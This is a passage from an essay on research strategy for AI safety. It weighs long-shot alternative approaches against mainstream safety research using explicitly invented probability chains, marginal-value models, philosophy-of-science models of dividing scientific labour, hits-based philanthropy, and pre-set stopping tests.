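or 0.225 per cent, about one in 444. The four numbers are invented. They fit the poor record of small groups, the shorter forecasts and the labs' weak incentives, but so would many others.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each step were twice as likely as estimated, the product would be 3.6 per cent, and if each were half as likely, it would be 0.014 per cent. The high figure is 256 times the low one, even though each estimate is off by only a factor of two. People can also go wrong by estimating the steps separately. Labs would adopt a highly competitive method more readily than an average one, so someone who estimates adoption with an average method in mind will get a total that is too low.

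The calculation also covers only one route, and the same group might supply a guardrail instead. Suppose the guardrail has a 30 per cent chance of working well, a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time, a 40 per cent chance of being installed by the labs, and a 10 per cent chance of then preventing a catastrophe that nothing else would have prevented. These invented figures multiply to 0.72 per cent, more than three times the chance of replacing the mainstream, even though the last step is much less likely here. LawZero's decision to start with a guardrail makes sense on numbers like these.

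### What one more researcher adds

A researcher choosing a field shouldn't compare the fields' total chances of success, because most of each total doesn't depend on her. She should compare marginal value, which is what one more person adds. A simple model gives a field with $n$ researchers this chance of success:

$$P\,(1 - e^{-n/N})$$

$P$ is the ceiling, the chance the field would have with unlimited researchers. $N$ measures how many people the field can use, since a field with $N$ researchers has reached 63 per cent of its ceiling. One more researcher adds about

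$$\frac{P}{N}\,e^{-n/N}$$

The table uses invented figures to compare mainstream safety research with an alternative. In the last row, the alternative's upper limit is the 0.225 per cent from the chain.

| Field | $P$ | $N$ | $n$ | Field's chance now | Added by one more researcher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream safety research | 20% | 500 | 1,500 | 19.0% | 0.0020 |
| Alternative, hopeful figure | 0.5% | 100 | 50 | 0.20% | 0.0030 |
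| Alternative, figure from the chain | 0.225% | 100 | 50 | 0.09% | 0.0014 |

If the hopeful figure is right, a newcomer adds more to the alternative than to mainstream research, even though the mainstream is nearly a hundred times as likely to succeed. This is because the 1,500 people in the mainstream field have already made most of the progress available there, unlike the 50 in the alternative. If the figure from the chain is right, the newcomer should join the mainstream.

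A small change in one estimate is enough to switch between the two answers. Raising the chance of the first step in the chain from 5 to 11 per cent raises the overall chance from 0.225 to about 0.5 per cent. The two fields are equally good when the overall chance is 0.33 per cent, which requires a first step of about 7 per cent. Nobody can tell a 5 per cent chance from an 11 per cent chance for something that has never been tried.

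The answer also depends on what the 0.225 per cent refers to. If it is the alternative's chance of success with its present 50 researchers, its ceiling must be higher, about 0.57 per cent. A newcomer then adds 0.0035 percentage points and should join it after all. People who quote a probability of success for an approach rarely explain whether they mean its chance with its present researchers or its ceiling.

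The mainstream figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions. With $N$ at 750 instead of 500, one more mainstream researcher adds 0.0036 points, which is more than the hopeful alternative adds. With $N$ at 300, she adds only 0.0004. So the comparison depends at least as much on how crowded mainstream safety research is as on how promising the alternative is, but advocates of alternatives tend to argue only about the promise.

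More data may not fix this. Muldoon and Weisberg argue in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that a research project's chance of success can't be an objective property that scientists discover. Phlogiston chemistry, the 18th-century theory that burning releases a substance, never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions, and researchers who thought DNA carried heredity were right all along. A probability between 0 and 1 therefore describes how somebody would bet, and informed people can bet differently.

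The estimates are therefore too imprecise for anyone to know whether the next safety researcher should join an alternative field. But the model does rule out some positions. If the ceiling is 0.5 per cent, newcomers should join the alternative until about 92 people work on it. If the ceiling is 0.225 per cent, they should stop at about 12, and below 0.2 per cent nobody should join. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about some 80 people, and neither would move the whole field. When the figures are this close, a researcher's own abilities should often decide where she works. Being twice as good at mathematical theory as at running experiments changes the comparison more than most of the arguments about $P$ do.

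### When approaches fail together

Humanity may need only one approach to work, so the important figure is the chance that at least one does. Two independent approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, give a 36 per cent chance that at least one works. If the two always succeed or fail together, adding the second leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

Most real pairs fall between these extremes. Suppose both approaches can work only if the labs take warnings seriously, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they will. If they do, each approach independently has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 32 per cent.

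Supporters of neglected approaches hope that whatever makes the labs' methods fail won't make theirs fail too. This is plausible for technical failures. LawZero's Predictor doesn't depend on reading a model's written reasoning, so it could work even if that safeguard disappeared. But a lab that ignored its own safety staff would probably ignore LawZero too. An alternative that the labs must adopt is therefore more likely to fail alongside mainstream safety research than its different mathematics suggests. A plan that works through regulators shares less of this risk, at least if the regulators can act without the labs' consent.

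The value of a newcomer's work on the alternative depends on how likely it is to succeed when mainstream research fails. The table's figure of 0.0030 points holds only if the alternative never succeeds when the mainstream does. If the two are independent, the figure falls to about 0.0025, because the mainstream would have solved the problem anyway 19 per cent of the time. If the mainstream also succeeds in half the cases where the alternative does, the figure falls to 0.0015, which is less than a newcomer would add to the mainstream.

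### Dividing a scientific workforce

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem for decades. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that on a morning in 1787 the evidence favours phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston before noon and on the new chemistry afterwards. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because nobody ever works on the less likely theory, even though it has almost an even chance of being right.

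His model for choosing between two methods uses the same curve as the table. Chemists want to know the structure of a molecule, and methods 1 and 2 have ceilings $p_1$ and $p_2$. He assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer and, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are $W$ chemists and both methods have the same $N$, the best number to put on method 1 is

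$$n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W + N \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)$$

Suppose there are 100 chemists, $N$ is 20, and the ceilings are 60 per cent for method 1 and 20 per cent for method 2. If all the chemists choose method 1, they have about a 60 per cent chance of success. The best division assigns 61 chemists to method 1 and 39 to method 2, which raises the chance to 74 per cent.

Kitcher then shows that a group of selfish chemists can do better than a group of high-minded ones. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. With all 100 on method 1, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to method 2 is alone on it and has a chance of nearly 1 per cent. Others follow until 85 remain on method 1, at which point nobody gains by switching. The community then has a 70 per cent chance of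 success, which is below the best possible but well above the 60 per cent it had when everyone used method 1.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. His second curve is

$$p\left(3x^2 - 2x^3\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of workers as a share of the number the method can use. If method 2 can use 20 people, a lone chemist realises less than 1 per cent of its potential. Her chance of the prize would fall to about 0.15 per cent, so she stays where she is, and so does everyone else. If a laboratory of 20 moves together, each member has a 1 per cent chance. Kitcher concludes that lab directors who can take their whole team with them may be good for science.

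This complicates the argument for neglected ideas. On the first curve, the earliest researchers in a field add the most, but on the second they add almost nothing until enough others arrive. A very neglected idea may then be a poor choice for one person but a good one for a group of 20. A funder who believes in critical mass should back one full team rather than give ten theorists separate grants. LawZero may already have enough researchers, but an independent researcher with two collaborators probably doesn't.

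Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies the idea to the practice of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats this practice as a way to divide up research effort, and finds it especially suitable when a second success adds little to the first. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, explain that scientists weigh the chance that a programme will succeed against the chance that, if it does, they will be the ones to make the discovery, so the most promising programme attracts the most people, but not all of them.

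If one complete solution to alignment were enough, alignment would meet Strevens's condition. But nobody awards a prize for solving it, and the existing rewards come much earlier, for tangible results and useful products. Rubin and Schneider point out that even in ordinary science, credit goes to whoever colleagues first associate with a discovery. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed, and John Bell got the credit when he found it again in 1964. Someone outside the main institutions therefore has less reason to expect credit, so the incentive Strevens describes is weaker for them.

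Kitcher and Strevens assume that every scientist knows how many colleagues work on each project and how adding people would affect it. Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much the models depend on these assumptions by simulating 500 scientists who could each see only nearby colleagues and who chose between two equally valuable projects, one easier than the other. The best division put most scientists on the harder project. But when they could see only about half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easier one, and when they could see less than about 30 per cent of that distance, nobody chose the harder one.

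The effect was smaller when the scientists held different beliefs about how easy the projects were. Up to about 12 per cent of the 500 ended up on the wrong project, again mostly the easier one. With only 50 scientists, 17 per cent wrongly chose the harder project instead. Alternative research is closer in size to the smaller group, so too many of its members could be working on harder projects even while the field as a whole is too cautious.

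### How long to disagree

In Kitcher's model, scientists only choose where to work. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's models of 2007 and 2010, among the most influential in this field, also let scientists learn from results. In each round, every simulated scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone then drops it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

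Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results made this mistake most often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, did better because unlucky results took longer to influence the whole group. But very stubborn scientists, who started with strong beliefs, did best when they shared everything. Scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs to keep its diversity for a while and then give it up.

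His example comes from medicine. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers. The researchers who dropped the idea in the 1950s acted reasonably, because the study they relied on was careful, even though it was wrong.

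*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, where learning is especially hard. The two methods in Zollman's model differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, which makes them very hard to tell apart, so his result is poor support for secrecy in general. The need for temporary diversity is better supported. It counts against a small, very confident group that publishes little, because such a group can neither persuade others nor find out that it is wrong.

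All these models describe conditions more favorable to long shots than those in alignment. Kitcher's chemists can recognize a correct answer, and Zollman's scientists get a clear result after every trial. If a safety method fails only in very powerful systems, its inventors get no such signal. The models give good reasons to keep somebody working on unpopular methods, but a funder can't use them to decide which ones or how many.

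### Paying for nine failures

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, will support work that is more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value is high enough. It calls this approach *hits-based giving*. For example, it considers a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths as good as one that would certainly prevent 500.

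In a talk from Open Philanthropy (2017), co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared such bets to venture capital, where one enormous success can pay for nine investments that fail. Philanthropy has had successes like this too. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

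Open Philanthropy admits that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, but replies that the donors on it were already prominent in their fields. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* took the doubt further and offered $1,500 for a study of the question. A funder that expects nine in ten grants to fail should at least count the failures, because for many years its results will look the same as those of a funder with no successes.

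Venture capitalists can also make enough bets that at least one will probably succeed. Ten independent bets with a 10 per cent chance each have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But if each bet has a 0.225 per cent chance, a funder would need 308 independent bets for an even chance of one success. There aren't 308 different ways of building AI to fund, so a funder of alternative paradigms should expect no successes and has to justify the grants by their expected value alone.

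Hits-based giving still usefully explains which habits a funder should drop. Open Philanthropy doesn't require strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts, because requiring any of these would have ruled out many of the greatest successes. Instead, it asks its staff to know a field deeply, consider the best and worst plausible results, and find out why other funders stayed away.

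### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

Large stakes alone are not enough to justify a bet, because they would seem to justify any expense for any chance of success, however small. Eight billion people are alive, so raising their chance of survival by 0.003 percentage points would save about 240,000 lives in expectation. Counting future generations can make that figure arbitrarily large. The same calculation would justify paying a stranger who claims, without evidence, that he can save the world.

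The best reply is that the stakes cancel when a researcher compares two ways of preventing the same catastrophe. A 0.0030 chance of preventing it is one and a half times a 0.0020 chance, whether the catastrophe would kill eight billion people or eliminate a trillion future lives. Inflating the stakes therefore can't make an alternative method look better than mainstream safety research. The objection still applies to comparisons with curing malaria, where the stakes differ and inflating those of the catastrophe can make both kinds of safety research look better.

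The reply doesn't help with chances that nobody can estimate. Someone can have reasons to give a method a 5 per cent chance of becoming competitive, such as the number of similar methods that did, but nobody has comparable reasons for choosing one in a million over one in a billion. When an argument needs a number that small, its result depends mostly on how the author happened to round it. This kind of reasoning should stop at about four steps, each of which someone can argue about.

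### Assuming the lucky breaks

People who expect a bad outcome often plan for the cases in which their work would matter. A theorist who needs 15 years may decide to assume that powerful AI is 15 years away, since otherwise nothing she does will help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is very pessimistic about humanity's chances, warned against making a habit of this. He argued that people who think all is lost if things are as they look will make one hopeful assumption, then another, until their plan depends on several that are almost certainly not all true.

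If a researcher assumes that her method will be competitive and ready in time, only two uncertain steps remain in the chain, with a combined probability of 15 per cent. The probability across all four steps is 0.225 per cent, so her assumption makes the project look 67 times more likely to succeed than it is.

Her reasoning is partly right, though. Once she has chosen the project, she should design it for the cases in which it can succeed, because effort spent on the others is wasted. For example, if a method could never be ready by 2028, she doesn't need to plan for a 2028 deadline. But assuming that AI will arrive later does damage when she uses it to choose between projects, or when it makes her careless about what her work does if AI arrives sooner. She can avoid both mistakes by keeping track of the project's overall chance of success, which means multiplying in the probability of every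 assumption before she compares projects. If a plan needs a lucky break, it should need only one, and that one should be unusually likely.

### Estimates that suit the estimator

The model's answer changes between 5 and 11 per cent, so anyone who already wants to do the work can pick a plausible figure that supports it. A lab employee can likewise justify mainstream work by picking a plausible estimate of how many researchers the mainstream can use.

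A similar bias would arise even if everyone were honest. Suppose there are 100 unusual projects, each with a true ceiling of 0.1 per cent, and that half the estimates are four times too high and half four times too low. Fifty projects will seem to have a ceiling of 0.4 per cent, which is above the break-even point, and people will join them even though their true ceiling is below it. The researchers working on any long shot are therefore mostly the ones who overrated it.

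A researcher can partly correct for this by asking someone with no stake in the project to estimate the probability of each step before either of them multiplies the estimates. She can also halve her own figure and check whether the bet is still worth making. The optimistic estimate of 0.5 per cent fails this check, because 0.25 per cent is below the break-even point.

Overconfidence may still be good for the field. Kitcher points to Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. Du Toit may have been unreasonable, and geology benefited. But his stubbornness placed little burden on other people. Funders and colleagues can be glad that such people exist without accepting their estimates.

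### When the long shot does harm

The estimate so far counts every failure as zero, but some failures do harm. In the chain, the method's safety survives adoption half the time, so there is also a 0.225 per cent chance that labs adopt the method and drop what made it safe. If dropping it turned one in five of those cases from a safe outcome into a catastrophe, the project's net benefit would fall to 0.18 per cent.

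A larger worry is that the labs may find something useful in the published work even if the method fails to become competitive, as it does in 95 per cent of cases. Because failure is so likely, even a small side effect could outweigh the benefit of success. If these findings raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points in each of those cases, the expected harm would be 0.19 points, more than the remaining benefit.

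A researcher should therefore examine the likely harm first. Tests that expose a model's deception, or a proof that a certain design can't work, do little to help anyone build a more powerful system, but a new learning algorithm may help a great deal. Given these numbers, a long shot that might speed up the labs is worth attempting only if it has a much higher chance of success or a credible way to keep its results from them.

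Open Philanthropy wants people to combine bold ideas with ordinary decency, whatever the estimated odds and payoff. It thinks that people convinced of an unpopular idea have done great harm by lying or using force to advance it. This limit is sensible for anyone relying on a small probability, because the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the rule against deceiving people.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

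A researcher can improve a poor bet considerably by testing early whether it has failed. Suppose a project would take five years, and a test after the first year would pass 90 per cent of methods that could become competitive and 20 per cent of those that couldn't. If the method starts with a 5 per cent chance of becoming competitive, a pass raises that to 19 per cent and a failure lowers it to 0.65 per cent. The product of all four steps becomes 0.86 per cent after a pass and 0.03 per cent after a failure.

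If the researcher stops whenever the test fails, she will work for 1.9 years on average instead of five, and will miss only one success in ten. Each year of her work then adds 2.3 times as much chance of success. The same improvement would raise the losing figure in the table from 0.0014 to about 0.0032, above the mainstream's 0.0020. This doesn't settle the comparison, because mainstream researchers can also abandon bad projects early, but a long shot gains more from stopping early because it fails more often.

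Researchers have to write down the test, with a date and a threshold, before they see the results, and preferably give it to somebody outside the project. Otherwise almost any result will seem to justify another year of work. The thresholds below are examples for a group building a new kind of model.

| What has to go right | A test to set now | A reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| The method is competitive | Train it at four sizes beside an ordinary model and project the gap to frontier scale | It would need more than twice the compute, after two serious attempts |
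| It is ready in time | Set a date for the smallest component that someone could use | The work takes twice as long as planned, or forecasts shorten by more than the time left |
| Someone adopts it | Offer the component to labs, customers and regulators | Nobody outside the group has tried it a year after it works |
| Its safety survives | Pay an outside team to remove the safeguards and keep the ability | The team succeeds cheaply, and the group can't control who has the method |
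| One more person still helps | Count the people in the field each year | The field has passed the size at which newcomers add more elsewhere |

Some projects can't be tested early. Byrnes expects the right brain-like algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it works, so he would learn little from a poor result in the first year. Kosoy's theory could take decades to finish. For such work, the limit has to be on time or money instead of performance. A researcher might commit five years and then leave unless someone who disagreed with her at the start has changed their mind. This also fits Zollman's finding, because researchers stay stubborn long enough to give an idea a proper trial, but not indefinitely.

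Events outside a project can also end it, as the labs' progress ended ARIA's planned machine-learning research. A group should list the outside conditions its plan depends on, such as labs remaining willing to test other people's methods, and check them as regularly as its own results.
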